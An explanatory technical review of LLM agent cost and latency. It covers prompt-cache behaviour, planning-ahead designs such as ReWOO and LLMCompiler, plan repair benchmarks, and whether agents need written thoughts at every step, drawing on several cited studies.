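Cost grows as the number of steps raised to the power 1.23, so a run with twice as many steps costs about 2.3 times as much. This is faster than proportional growth (an exponent of 1) but slower than growth with the square (an exponent of 2). The number of steps explained 84% of the variance in the logarithm of cost, compared with 4% for the average size of the observations.

Longer runs would almost have to cost more, because the cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its steps. The exponent is more informative, because steps of equal cost would give an exponent of 1. It is lower than the local exponent of about 1.6 that the worked example's formula gives at 90 steps. One likely reason is that the longer runs had smaller observations. Between the shortest tenth of runs and the longest tenth, the median number of steps rose from 36 to 168 and the median cost rose sevenfold,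 while the typical observation shrank from 655 tokens to 334.

The simulation may also overstate the savings from caching, because it assumes that the provider never deletes anything from the cache during a run. Under this assumption, ignoring caching would overestimate costs by a factor of 7.1. That factor would fall to 4.0 if the cache worked at 90% of this ideal, and to 1.45 at 50%. Kumar and Pandey also assumed that the model's reasoning does not stay in the context. This matches Qwen's standard format, but MiniMax trains its M2 models to carry their reasoning forward, so the simulation may understate the cost of the MiniMax runs.

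Kumar and Pandey used published records that exclude every run that reached its step limit, so their results miss some of the longest and most expensive failures. They also didn't test whether an agent could complete the same tasks in fewer steps, so the results show where the money goes but don't prove that cutting steps could save it.

Shortening observations, a more common way to save money, helped less than their large share of the context might suggest. An ideal method that shrank every observation to 5% of its length, for free and with no useful information lost, would have saved 48% to 60%. Kumar and Pandey priced a realistic version, in which a cheaper model summarises nearly every observation, and found a saving of 11% to 19%. Truncating the observations saved just as much. Summarising only the largest observations raised the cost in two of the four combinations of model and program,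 because large observations often arrived too late for the savings to cover the price of the extra call.

A simple rule explains the importance of timing. If the summary is very short, it saves money when

steps remaining > input price of the cheaper model / cached price of the main model

At current Anthropic prices, cached tokens cost a Fable 5.2 agent $0.20 per million. A summary by Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 per million input tokens, pays off almost immediately, but one by Sonnet 5.5, at $2, pays off only after more than ten further steps. These thresholds leave out the price of writing the summary, so the real ones are somewhat higher.

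### Cache rates in everyday use

In real sessions, caches come close to the simulated ideal, though pauses reduce the savings. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs from about eight months of their own work with two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The logs cover 43 developers, 4,265 sessions and 357,161 steps, with token counts from the providers. The cache supplied 95.7% of the input.

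Most of the cache misses came after a user had paused. The cache supplied 97.5% of the input for calls triggered by a tool result but only 84.4% for calls triggered by a user's message, because providers delete stored text after a while. Misses began to appear after gaps of about five minutes, and after an hour almost every call missed. Without the misses caused by users' pauses, the total cost would have been up to 12.8% lower.

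A single cache miss can be expensive because the contexts are long. The median step read about 119,000 tokens from the cache, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214, including any reasoning. At a tenth of the input price, the cached tokens cost as much as 11,900 ordinary input tokens. If the provider had to process and store them again at 1.25 times the input price, they would cost as much as 148,750 ordinary input tokens, which is about the price of ten more steps.

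Zhu and colleagues found that reading cached input made up 59.5% of the total cost, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%. In the 20-step example, output accounts for about half of the cost. The difference comes mostly from the length of the context, and it affects how useful a thought must be to justify its cost.

If C is the average length of the context, thoughts save money when they remove at least roughly this share of an agent's steps:

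mq / (kC + r + m(q + a))

The numerator is the price of writing one thought, and the denominator is the price of a step that includes it. With the example's average context of 6,750 tokens, the formula gives 38%, close to the exact figure of 36%. For the median step in *TraceLab*, adding a 150-token thought would have to save only about 5% of the steps to break even. Including the cost of rereading the thoughts, which the formula leaves out, would raise this to about 10% in a run of 100 steps.

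The 5% figure uses prices from when the developers did their work. With Fable 5.2's discount on cached tokens, it would be about 13%.

The logs also show that providers do not always keep the results they computed while the model wrote a thought and an action, although the worked example assumes they do. Claude models and GPT-5.5 mostly processed their earlier output again as new input, while GPT-5.4 mostly reused it. With reprocessing, the user pays for a thought once as output, once as new input and then at the cached price. In the example, this raises the interleaved cost from 40,400 to 43,900 and the acting-only cost from 22,600 to 23,400, so the ratio becomes 1.9.

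Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, used company records to follow one developer at the electronics manufacturer Pegatron for two 28-day periods. In the first, the developer used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and 99.3% of the 15.3 billion input tokens came from the cache. Caching cut the bill by 88.6%, from about $77,000 to about $8,800 at listed prices.

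Cache reads still account for about 87% of the $8,800 cost, and output for about 6%. The average request contained about 480,000 input tokens, so rereading remained the main expense even with a 90% discount.

In the second period, the developer used GLM models on the company's own computers with a different agent program, and the cache rate was 86.4%. The model, the program and the server all changed at once, so the records can't show which of them lowered the rate. The lower rate also affects cost differently in this period, because the company pays for its hardware by the hour rather than by the token.

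Coding agents are a favourable case for caching. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured ten kinds of agent and found cache rates of up to 99% for Claude Code, which keeps the beginning of its context fixed and adds new text at the end. The rate was 1% or less for DeepResearch, which rearranges its context or fetches new material at every turn. The first row of the price table is the most accurate for an agent of that kind.

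### How caches fail

A prefix cache can reuse the context only up to the first token that has changed. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) used this to measure what caching saves for agents that searched the web to answer research questions, with instructions 10,000 tokens long. For the comparison without caching, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues put a new random identifier at the start of the instructions in every request, so that nothing matched.

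Caching saved 41% to 80% of the cost, depending on the model. It saved around 80% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 46% for GPT-4o, whose cached tokens cost half the normal price instead of a tenth. Caching the instructions alone saved about as much as caching the whole conversation, because the instructions were so long. In a coding session that builds up hundreds of thousands of tokens, caching only the instructions would save far less.

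Developers often break the cache by accident. A timestamp or session number near the start of the instructions has the same effect as the random identifier. Tool descriptions usually come early in the context, so changing the list of available tools can invalidate everything cached after it. Lumer and colleagues recommend putting details that change after the fixed instructions and keeping the tools the same throughout.

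Short contexts may not qualify for the discount. In January 2026, the minimum length was 1,024 tokens for the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study and 4,096 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the 4,096-token minimum, the interleaved agent in the 20-step example would reach the required length in its sixth call and get its first discount in the seventh.

In *Silent and Costly*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how caching faults arise by examining 120 that developers had found and fixed in ten popular open-source agents. Only 12 of the faults caused a crash. In 86 cases, the agent kept working normally but cost more or ran more slowly than it should have. In the other 22, the cache worked but the program misreported how much the cache was used.

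Some of the faults were tiny. PrivateGPT, a program for asking questions about private documents, put the exact time at the top of its instructions, so the beginning changed with every request. The developers fixed this by giving only the date. Hermes-Agent rebuilt its instructions on every turn, which raised costs by roughly 75%. Other programs listed the same data in a different order each time, which prevented an exact match without changing the meaning. The most common fault was a check that allowed caching only for models with certain names, so a new or renamed model lost the discount.

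Ordinary tests don't catch these faults because the agent's answers stay correct, so Zhang and colleagues built a program that looks for them in the code. It found 32 more in 571 other projects, and developers had confirmed 21 of them by the time the study appeared.

In the 20-step example, a timestamp at the start of the context would raise the interleaved cost from 40,400 to 155,000. If the provider charges 1.25 times the input price to store text, the cost could reach 188,750, more than it would be without caching, because the agent would pay to store the whole context at every step and never reuse it.

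Switching to a cheaper model in the middle of a run also loses the cache, because one model can't use another's stored results. Kumar and Pandey point out that the cheaper model's normal input price must therefore be compared with the main model's cached price. Sonnet 5.5's list price is a quarter of Fable 5.2's, but reading the context afresh with Sonnet costs $2 per million tokens, while rereading it from Fable's cache costs $0.20. For a step that writes 200 tokens, switching costs more than it saves once the context exceeds about 3,300 tokens. A separate call that gives the cheaper model only a short extract avoids this problem and leaves the main model's cache intact.

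Many agents compact their context when it gets too long, replacing the record so far with a summary. This can save money because it shortens the context, even though the text after the instructions no longer matches the cache. If the interleaved agent in the example ran for 200 steps and wrote a 1,000-token summary after every 40, it would cost about 540,000 instead of 1,290,000. With a fixed interval between summaries, the cost grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square.

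The calculation assumes that the summary preserves everything the agent needs. If it omits something, the agent may have to repeat steps, which would reduce the saving. Fewer than one in ten of the *TraceLab* sessions had any compaction, and it usually happened only when the context was close to the model's limit.

### Charges that caching does not reduce

Some models become more expensive per token once the context passes a certain length, so the cost can jump from one step to the next. According to OpenAI's specifications and pricing page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's input and cached tokens cost twice as much in requests of more than 272,000 tokens. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic multiplies every token price by five above 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards that length. Anthropic charges the same rate up to a million tokens for its other recent models.

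Tools can cost more than the model does. Chang and colleagues estimated that the computers on which an agent ran its machine-learning experiments accounted for over 99% of the cost of each request. For such an agent, a few thousand thoughts add little to the total cost, and a thought that prevents one useless experiment could save as much money as all of them cost.

Tool fees can change the comparison. Anthropic charges one cent for each web search. If every action in the 20-step example is a search and the model is Sonnet 5.5, the interleaved run costs about 7 cents for tokens and 20 cents for searches. For the same money, the acting-only agent could take 34 steps if only tokens are counted, but fewer than 23 if searches are included, so the interleaved run costs less if its thoughts save at least three searches.

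## How long does each design take, and does planning ahead shorten it?

A reasoning-only answer is usually the fastest because it takes one model call and no tools. An agent waits for each model call and tool in turn, so its speed depends on how many steps must run in sequence. Planning ahead can remove most of the model calls from that sequence. This saves a lot of time when tools are fast and the agent can predict which calls it needs, but much less when slow tools account for most of the wait. The main drawback is that a plan made in advance can't take account of what the tools return.

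### Where the time goes

At each step, the user waits for the model to start writing, for it to finish, and for the tool to run. Suppose that step t has a wait of fₜ seconds before the first token, an output of wₜ tokens and a tool that runs for dₜ seconds. If the model writes v tokens per second, a run of N steps lasts

T = Σ (fₜ + wₜ/v + dₜ)

where the sum runs over all N steps. If a step makes several independent tool calls at once, dₜ is the time of the slowest call instead of the total.

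The wait before the first token includes the time spent processing the context and any queueing at the provider. A prefix cache keeps the processing time short. In a coding agent that Chang and colleagues measured, processing time depended on the amount of new text, not the length of the whole context.

Zhu and colleagues used the *TraceLab* logs of everyday coding work to estimate how quickly Codex responds. With about 12,000 tokens of context, the typical wait before the first token was 1.5 seconds and the writing speed was 74 tokens per second. Near 185,000 tokens, the wait rose to 2.9 seconds and the speed fell to 55 tokens per second. Across both agents in the logs, the median tool call took 0.3 seconds, but the mean was 18.4 seconds because the 4% of calls that lasted more than a minute took up 85% of all tool time.

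The 20-step example used for costs has thoughts of 150 tokens, actions of 50 and a context that stays below 12,000 tokens. At the speeds for short contexts, with one tool call per step, the times are:

| Design | Waiting for first tokens | Writing | Tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-only, 1,500 tokens | 2 | 20 | 0 | 22 |
| Acting-only, median tool time | 30 | 14 | 6 | 50 |
| Interleaved, median tool time | 30 | 54 | 6 | 90 |
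| Acting-only, mean tool time | 30 | 14 | 368 | 412 |
| Interleaved, mean tool time | 30 | 54 | 368 | 452 |

*Seconds per run.*

The reasoning-only agent spends most of its time writing. With fast tools, the acting-only agent spends most of its time waiting for the model to start responding, while the interleaved agent spends most of its time writing. When tools take the mean time to run, both agents spend most of their time waiting for them, and the thoughts add only about 10% to the total time.

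Thoughts can therefore save time more easily when tools are slow. In the time an interleaved agent takes for 20 steps, an acting-only agent could take about 36 steps with fast tools but only 22 with average ones. To make up for the time they add, thoughts have to eliminate about 16 steps with fast tools and two with average ones.

Real sessions show the same split. The median request in *TraceLab* spent 28.8 seconds on model output and 0.3 seconds on tools, but tools accounted for about 60% of all response time because they usually caused the very long waits. Chang and colleagues found that tools and environments took at least as much time as the model in five of the ten kinds of agent they tested. The simulated desktop took over 70% of the time for a computer-use agent, and experiments took 90% for a machine-learning research agent.

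For Codex, the tool was not running during 19% of the time between a tool request and its result. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approving commands causes some of the longest delays.

### Writing the whole plan first

An agent can make fewer model calls if the model plans every tool call before any tool runs. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) does this with three parts. A planner writes the list of tool calls, with a placeholder for each result. A worker runs the calls in order and fills in the placeholders. A solver then writes the answer from the plan and all the results.

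For the Apple Remote question, a plan might look like this:

1. #E1 = Wikipedia[Apple Remote]
2. #E2 = LLM[Which program was the remote made for, according to #E1?]
3. #E3 = Wikipedia[#E2]
4. #E4 = LLM[What else can control #E2, according to #E3?]

The third line can refer to a program that the planner has not yet identified, because the worker replaces #E2 with "Front Row" when it reaches that line. The second and fourth lines use a language model as a tool, which adds model calls, but these are short and don't include the whole record. The planner and solver each run once, however long the plan is. This avoids the repeated reading that makes an interleaved agent's token use grow with the square of the number of steps.

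With GPT-3.5 on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, ReWOO answered 42.4% correctly using an average of 1,986 tokens, while ReAct answered 40.8% correctly using 9,795. Over six public benchmarks, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate.

ReWOO would probably save less today. The HotpotQA prompt contained six worked examples, which ReAct processed again at every step, and ReAct's examples included long Wikipedia results that ReWOO's left out. On the four tests where both systems had a single example from an unrelated task, ReWOO used 24% to 50% fewer tokens. Xu and colleagues also counted every token at full price, but prefix caching now makes repeated tokens much cheaper.

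The Apple Remote question also shows the weakness of this design. The search for "Front Row" returned only a list of similar names, and the step-by-step agents chose the right page from it. The plan above would instead pass the list to its fourth line, which expects an article.

Xu and colleagues found similar failures. In one, the plan looked up a person on Wikipedia and then tried to extract the person's age from a page that didn't give it. They labelled 100 failed HotpotQA runs from each system, sometimes with more than one cause per run:

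| Cause of failure | ReAct | ReWOO |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reasoning | 76 | 51 |
| Tool found nothing useful | 20 | 29 |
| Ran out of context | 18 | 0 |
| Wrong conclusion from good evidence | 3 | 11 |

When ReAct's tools failed, it often switched back and forth between them until it reached the context limit. ReWOO never ran out of context because it does not run in a loop.

In another test, every tool returned "No evidence found". ReAct's accuracy fell to zero and ReWOO's to 13.2%. Xu and colleagues describe ReWOO as relatively robust, but this result doesn't show that it recovered. ReWOO reached the end of its plan and could still guess, but it did much worse than the same model answering directly without tools, which got 37.8% right.

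### Running independent calls together

ReWOO reduces the number of model calls but still runs its tools one after another. LLMCompiler, from *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023), goes further by running tools in parallel where possible. It borrows an idea from compilers, which translate code for a processor and look for instructions that can run at the same time.

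If a user asks how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's, the planner writes three tasks: search for Microsoft's value, search for Apple's, and calculate the required rise from the two results. It also records that the calculation depends on both searches. A second component starts each task once the results that task needs are available, so both searches begin immediately. A third component runs the tools. If the results show that a different approach is needed, the system can send them back to the planner for a new set of tasks.

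Kim and colleagues compared LLMCompiler with ReAct and with an OpenAI feature, introduced at about the same time, that let a model issue several tool calls in one output.

| Test | ReAct | OpenAI's parallel calls | LLMCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, two independent searches | 7.12 | 4.42 | 3.95 |
| Film recommendations, eight independent searches | 20.47 | 7.42 | 5.47 |
| ParallelQA, searches followed by calculations | 35.90 | 19.29 | 16.69 |

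*Average seconds per question, with OpenAI models.*

LLMCompiler was 1.8 to 3.7 times as fast as ReAct and cost between a third and a seventh as much. Its accuracy was about the same on HotpotQA and ParallelQA and nearly five points higher on film recommendations. But OpenAI's parallel calls, which don't require a complete plan, saved 85% to 87% as much time on each test. Most of the benefit therefore came from making independent calls at the same time, which a step-by-step agent can also do.

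The tests also suited parallel calls, because Kim and colleagues used only the HotpotQA questions that compare two things, such as the nationalities of two film directors. Parallel calls would have helped little with the Apple Remote question, because an agent has to find the program's name before it can search for the program.

With GPT-4 on WebShop, the simulated shop, LLMCompiler was slower than ReAct (26.7 seconds against 19.9) but bought the right product more often (55.6% of the time against 35.2%). Part of the extra time went on examining all the products that a search returned, typically ten, whereas ReAct tended to choose before it had enough information.

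Current agents make little use of parallel tool calls. In *TraceLab*, the average step made 1.2 calls. Many coding steps have to wait for the previous result, so it's unclear from the logs how many calls could have run together.

### One program that makes many calls

A model can also write a short program that calls the tools. *ProgAgent* (2026) describes this method, programmatic tool calling, in which the results stay in the program's variables and only what the program prints enters the model's context.

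Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) illustrates the difference with the question of which employees in a department overspent their travel budget. A step-by-step agent gets a list of 20 people, requests each person's expenses and reads more than 2,000 entries. With programmatic calling, the model writes a program that fetches all the expenses in parallel, adds them up, compares them with the budgets and prints the names of the two or three people who overspent. This reduces the material entering the context from 200 kilobytes to 1 kilobyte.

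Anthropic reports that this method reduced average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. A program that makes 20 tool calls also saves at least 19 model calls. If each model call involves a 1.5-second wait, that would cut about 29 seconds from a run, not counting any time saved because the model writes less.

Programs have an advantage over ReWOO's plans because they can contain conditions and loops. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that ReWOO is impractical for a task such as finding a vase in an unfamiliar room and putting it in a safe. Their example has 26 places to search besides the safe, and the planner has to list them all because it doesn't know where the vase is. If there is one vase and every place is equally likely, an agent that stops when it finds the vase will search 13.5 places on average. A program that checks each result in a loop can also stop then.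 It can handle any result its author anticipated, but an unexpected one still requires another model call.

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, had 14 models write programs that call tools and compared the results with ordinary tool calls. On the main test, 11 models were at least as accurate with programs. The other three, all older OpenAI models, often wrote line breaks incorrectly, so their programs failed to run. On tasks with a chain of calls, programs were more accurate for six models and less accurate for seven, but they were 18.8 percentage points more accurate in chains of 12 or more calls.

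The experiment shows that most current models can make the right tool calls from a program, but it doesn't test how well they handle what real tools return, which is an important part of real work. The tools were stand-ins that only recorded the model's request. When calls were chained, the model worked out the intermediate values from its own knowledge instead of receiving them from a tool.

Programs also helped when a task required many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 started to leave out calls when it had to request around 70 at once in the ordinary format, but it made all 100 when it wrote a program.

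Evidence from office tasks is also mixed. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) finds that programmatic calling used fewer tokens than direct calls, with similar or slightly better results. Agents that worked only through a command line did better than both on quality and cost. These agents can also combine many operations in one step, but an organisation may not want to let them run arbitrary commands.

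*Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) points out that repairing a program that failed halfway and running it again may repeat actions that had already succeeded. If a program sends 12 emails and crashes on the 13th, a simple restart sends the first 12 again. The system has to record completed actions and skip them, unless the program only reads data.

### Plans that a model reviews along the way

Plan-and-execute agents plan ahead but can revise the plan in response to results. One model call writes a list of subtasks, an executor carries out the first, and a replanner decides whether to continue, change the plan or finish. These reviews run one after another, so they can take as much time as planning was meant to save.

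*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a plan-and-execute system with and without web search, using several models. Web search added a median of 34.1 seconds to a run because the agent had to wait for the searches and reviews. The cost fell slightly because the planner had more concrete information and wrote shorter plans, averaging a few hundred tokens per call instead of more than 1,500. Median accuracy also fell slightly, and only a third of runs improved.

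Ma and colleagues also compared plan-and-execute with CRAG, a system designed for finding and checking documents. CRAG had a median time of 42.8 seconds and an average accuracy of 70.6%, compared with 101.5 seconds and 48.3% for plan-and-execute. The middle half of plan-and-execute runs lasted from 31 to 357 seconds. In some runs, the executor found the correct answer but the replanner kept rejecting it until time ran out.

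This comparison shows that a replanner can waste a lot of time if it evaluates results poorly. It doesn't show that planning is slower than working step by step, because it didn't include a plain ReAct agent and CRAG had the advantage of specialising in retrieval.

### Repairing a partly executed plan

A replanner has to find out what went wrong and change the plan without redoing work that succeeded. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests these abilities separately. In each of its 10,626 test cases, a model receives a partly executed graph of tool calls, like LLMCompiler's, and the latest results. The graph contains one or more errors, such as a missing dependency, a wrong argument or an unnecessary call. The model has to explain what happened and write an updated graph.

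A second model scored the explanation and most aspects of the repair. The repair score covers whether the new plan changes only what it needs to, fixes any knock-on errors, keeps to the original goal and avoids unnecessary steps. It also includes a measure of speed. If the best plan needs G rounds and the agent completes the task in T rounds, it scores

min(1, G/T)

and it scores zero if it fails. An agent that takes eight rounds when four would have been enough scores 0.5.

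| Model | Diagnosis | Repair | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8 | 41.2 | 92.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 55.2 | 94.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.4 | 58.2 | 94.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 48.2 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 25.7 | 91.8 |

*Scores out of 100, and completed tasks in per cent, for errors from the latest round only.*

Every model scored higher on diagnosis than on repair. GPT-5.2 scored highest on diagnosis but was only average at repair among the 17 configurations tested. The two scores use different criteria, so a 40-point gap doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 failed to repair 40% of the errors it found. Nearly all the models still completed more than 90% of tasks.

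The extra rounds matter more for waiting time. Qwen3-8B completed about 92% of its tasks but averaged 36.5 out of 100 on the speed measure. Its average for completed tasks was therefore about 40, the score for taking two and a half times as many rounds as necessary.

Guan and colleagues broke down results by type of error for two models, and both found unnecessary calls the hardest to diagnose. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 69 on these, compared with 84 on wrong arguments. An unnecessary call usually returns a normal result, and step-by-step agents also tend to miss errors that don't produce a message. Most models did somewhat worse when errors had spread over several rounds, although GPT-5.2's scores hardly changed.

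*ParaRecover* used simulated tools, and its judge gave exactly the same score as a person in 81% of checks. Guan and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to step-by-step agents, so their results can't show whether repairing a plan is harder than correcting course one action at a time.

### When does planning ahead save time?

Suppose the model in the 20-step example can predict all 20 tool calls. It writes a 600-token program, waits for the tools to run and then writes a 200-token answer. The two model calls take about 14 seconds. If the tools still run one after another, the run takes 20 seconds at the median tool time, compared with 90 for the interleaved agent. At the mean tool time, it takes 382 seconds, compared with 452.

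The program could also run independent calls in parallel, but this helps less when one call is much slower than the rest. If one call takes 300 of the 368 seconds of tool time, running all 20 in parallel still takes 300 seconds.

The saving also has to cover the cases in which the plan fails. Let P be the time for a planned run and S the time for a step-by-step run. If the plan fails with probability x, and the agent then starts again step by step, planning ahead saves time on average when

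P + xS < S, or x < 1 − P/S

With fast tools, planning ahead is faster even if up to 78% of plans fail. With tools of average speed running one after another, it is faster only if fewer than about 15% fail, because a failed plan wastes several minutes of tool time. If the agent can reuse the results of a failed plan, planning ahead stays faster at higher failure rates.

The calculation assumes that the agent notices the failure and that starting again does no harm, so it suits a search through 50 documents much better than a series of payments. Planning also saves little when each result determines the next action. When tracking down an unfamiliar software fault, for example, the model can plan only one or two calls before it needs to see a result. An agent can still combine calls in the predictable parts of such a task, such as reading ten files at once before deciding which one to change.

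## Does an agent need a thought at every step?

An agent doesn't need a written thought at every step. In tests with a small model, an agent could do without a thought in the middle of a run, but it did worse without the thought at the start or the end. Whether to keep earlier thoughts in the context is a separate choice, which matters most when the model would struggle to work them out again. A reader can sometimes use an earlier plan to explain a step that has no thought, if nothing has since changed the plan.

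### Between acting-only and a thought at every step

The share of an agent's steps that include a thought can range from 0, for acting-only agents, to 1, for agents that think before every action. In 2022, Yao and colleagues used a thought before every action for answering questions, but only occasional thoughts for long tasks such as the household game.

ReAct does not test how often an agent should think. Its closest comparison replaces the agent's usual thoughts with more frequent status reports in the style of Inner Monologue, which lowered the overall success rate in the household game. But those reports also left out common-sense guesses about where to look, which may explain the gap better than their frequency. On cleaning chores, the agent with frequent reports did better, at 68% against 58%.

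Shortening every thought has different effects from leaving some out. In experiments by He and colleagues, a mathematics agent's scores rose with the token limit on each thought and then levelled off, at a higher limit for hard problems than for easy ones. With a very low limit, the agent could do worse than a version trained without thoughts, because its reasoning was shallow or stopped partway. An agent with few tokens available may therefore do better with a few complete thoughts than with an incomplete one at every step.

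### Which thoughts can an agent leave out?

*Agent-Omit* (Ning, Fang and colleagues, 2026) looked for unnecessary thoughts in runs of up to 12 steps by Qwen3-8B in WebShop, the simulated shop. Thoughts made up 45.1% of the tokens, observations 52.2% and actions 2.7%. The model wrote the most in the first two steps, when it was planning.

Ning and colleagues removed the thought from a single step, let the agent finish, and repeated this for each step on 200 tasks. Removing a middle thought reduced token use and could raise accuracy, but removing the first or last thought did harm. They suggest that the first thought matters because it contains the plan, and that without a late thought the agent has to write more to recover its line of reasoning. The agent could also do without the observations from steps 2, 4 and 6, but not the later ones.

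The accuracy gains are weak evidence. Untrained Qwen3-8B completed only about 7% of WebShop tasks, or 14 of 200, so one or two lucky purchases would visibly raise its score. The method described also removes a thought after the model has generated it. If the model had already used that thought to choose its action, the test measures whether later steps needed the thought, not whether the model needed to write it.

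### Training an agent to leave thoughts out

The thoughts an agent can skip vary from task to task, so Ning and colleagues trained the model to decide which ones to skip. At each step it can write an empty thought, and it can also issue a command that removes an earlier observation from its context.

They began by applying the removal test to recorded runs, marking a thought or observation as unnecessary if the run still succeeded with fewer tokens without it. They then removed the marked items and trained the model to imitate the shortened runs, using 2,100 to 3,300 examples for each type of task. Some examples covered a single step and taught the format. Others covered whole runs and also taught the model to carry on without trying to recover what it had dropped.

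Next came reinforcement learning, with this reward for a complete run:

0.8 × task reward + 0.2 × share of tokens saved

The second term is zero if the run fails. If a success counts as 1, a successful run that saves 30% of its tokens scores 0.86, and one that saves nothing scores 0.80. A failed run scores zero however short it is, so the model can't raise its score by skipping thoughts it needs.

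Removing observations complicates this kind of training because the context no longer contains the text that led the model to remove them. The researchers therefore also trained on separate copies of the removal steps with the context intact, and rewarded these copies only for leading to a correct result.

| Test | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Untrained, earlier thoughts deleted | Agent-Omit |
|---|---|---|---|
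| DeepSearch (questions that need a search engine) | 17.8 (8,281) | 10.3 (5,234) | 24.6 (4,356) |
| WebShop (shopping) | 6.9 (16,741) | 5.3 (11,264) | 23.6 (8,764) |
| TextCraft (crafting items, as in Minecraft) | 55.0 (19,587) | 57.0 (12,274) | 87.0 (7,328) |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid) | 60.8 (19,162) | 52.6 (13,368) | 84.4 (6,643) |
| SciWorld (simulated experiments) | 2.5 (17,052) | 2.8 (11,206) | 18.5 (9,643) |

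*Success in per cent, with average tokens in brackets. Ning and colleagues also give 26.6% for Agent-Omit on DeepSearch.*

The trained agent used 43% to 65% fewer tokens. On average, it left out thoughts or observations from three or four steps per run, mostly between steps 3 and 10.

The trained model's higher success rates may come from practice rather than from thinking less, because it had practised on hundreds or thousands of tasks of each type and the untrained model had not. The study didn't include a model with the same training that wrote a thought at every step, so the two effects can't be separated. The evidence on token savings is clearer. Without the reward for using fewer tokens, reinforcement learning saved no more than the imitation stage had.

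Acting-only agents can still use far fewer tokens. In the same tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning off completed 77% of the TextCraft tasks with 1,768 tokens, about a quarter of what Agent-Omit used. But DeepSeek-V3.2 is a far larger model, so each token takes more computation.

For an agent with a working prefix cache, skipping thoughts is a safer way to save money than removing old observations, a difference that token counts alone don't show. If the interleaved agent in the 20-step cost example skipped its thoughts in steps 6 to 15 and still finished in 20 steps, the run would cost about 31,500 instead of 40,400, a saving of 22%. Removing an old observation can raise the cost, because the cache works only up to the first change. If the agent removed the observation from step 3 just before its eleventh call, the shorter context would save the price of about 300 ordinary input tokens over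 the rest of the run. But the provider would have to process about 3,200 cached tokens again, which would add about 2,900.

### Should earlier thoughts stay in the context?

An agent can write a thought at every step and still lose its earlier ones. In the earlier notation, three different agents might reach their third action like this:

Earlier thoughts kept: (q, ℓ₁, a₁, o₁, ℓ₂, a₂, o₂) → ℓ₃, a₃

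Earlier thoughts deleted: (q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂) → ℓ₃, a₃

Third thought omitted: (q, ℓ₁, a₁, o₁, ℓ₂, a₂, o₂) → a₃

If the program deletes earlier thoughts, the model can produce new reasoning but has to work out any earlier conclusions again. MiniMax (2025) reported measurements of this effect on its M2 model in a company post.

| Benchmark | Earlier thoughts deleted | Earlier thoughts kept |
|---|---|---|
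| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| Tau² (simulated customer service) | 64 | 87 |
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | 31.4 | 44.0 |
| GAIA (questions for general assistants) | 67.9 | 75.7 |
| xBench (agent tasks) | 66.0 | 72.0 |

*Scores out of 100.*

Keeping the thoughts helped on every benchmark, by 2 to 23 points. The post omits the number of runs and the part of Tau² the company used, so the largest gain is hard to interpret. MiniMax's 2026 report on the M2 series describes the same kind of test without numbers and lists software engineering among the tasks with particularly large gains, although software repair gained the least in the published figures.

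These gains seem to conflict with the file-lock experiment, in which keeping old thoughts helped little over eight turns and more over sixteen. One reason is that new thoughts had already made violations so rare in the eight-turn runs that there was little left to improve. Mouseli and Moayedi also found that most of the agent's visible replies briefly noted its reasoning, so deleting the thoughts did not always delete their conclusions.

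Run length can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSearch runs have at most eight steps, yet deleting earlier thoughts cut Qwen3-8B's score there from 17.8% to 10.3%. How easily the model can reconstruct what it has lost probably matters more. In the file-lock task, it can recount the flips from a short history. In TextCraft, where deletion did no harm, it can check its inventory at any time. In a web search, it would have to reread several pages to work out which leads it had ruled out and why. In mathematics, deleting thoughts can also lose partial results, and keeping thoughts raised the scores of He and colleagues' agent on all seven of their benchmarks, by 3% to 16% of the original score on the five for which they give figures.

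MiniMax trained M2 on runs that carried the reasoning forward, so deleting it gives the model a kind of context it rarely saw in training. Some of M2's drop in performance may come from this mismatch, so the figures may overstate what a model trained differently would gain from keeping its earlier thoughts.

Model developers differ on whether to keep a model's earlier thoughts. Qwen's standard format deletes them but keeps the visible replies, while MiniMax tells developers to send M2's complete output back with every request. But in MiniMax's 2026 web-search tests, the surrounding program discarded all earlier replies and tool results once the context passed 30% of its maximum length.

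The software between the model and the user can also drop the model's reasoning by accident. In November 2025, MiniMax reported that OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface had no way to return reasoning to a model. Anthropic's interface did, but many applications failed to use it for models other than Claude. An agent that loses its reasoning this way still works, but less well, so its developer may not notice the loss.

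### Replacing written thoughts with vectors

A model can also do extra computation before an action without writing any words. Jung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning*, replace some thoughts with four vectors, which are lists of numbers. Normally, a model turns its internal state into a token and then takes that token as its next input. In this method, a small added network g turns the internal state h directly into the next input z, without choosing a token:

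z₁ = g(h₀), z₂ = g(h₁), z₃ = g(h₂), z₄ = g(h₃)

At the start of each step, the model produces a marker that selects either the four vectors or an ordinary written thought. It then writes its action. Researchers call using vectors instead of a written thought "latent reasoning".

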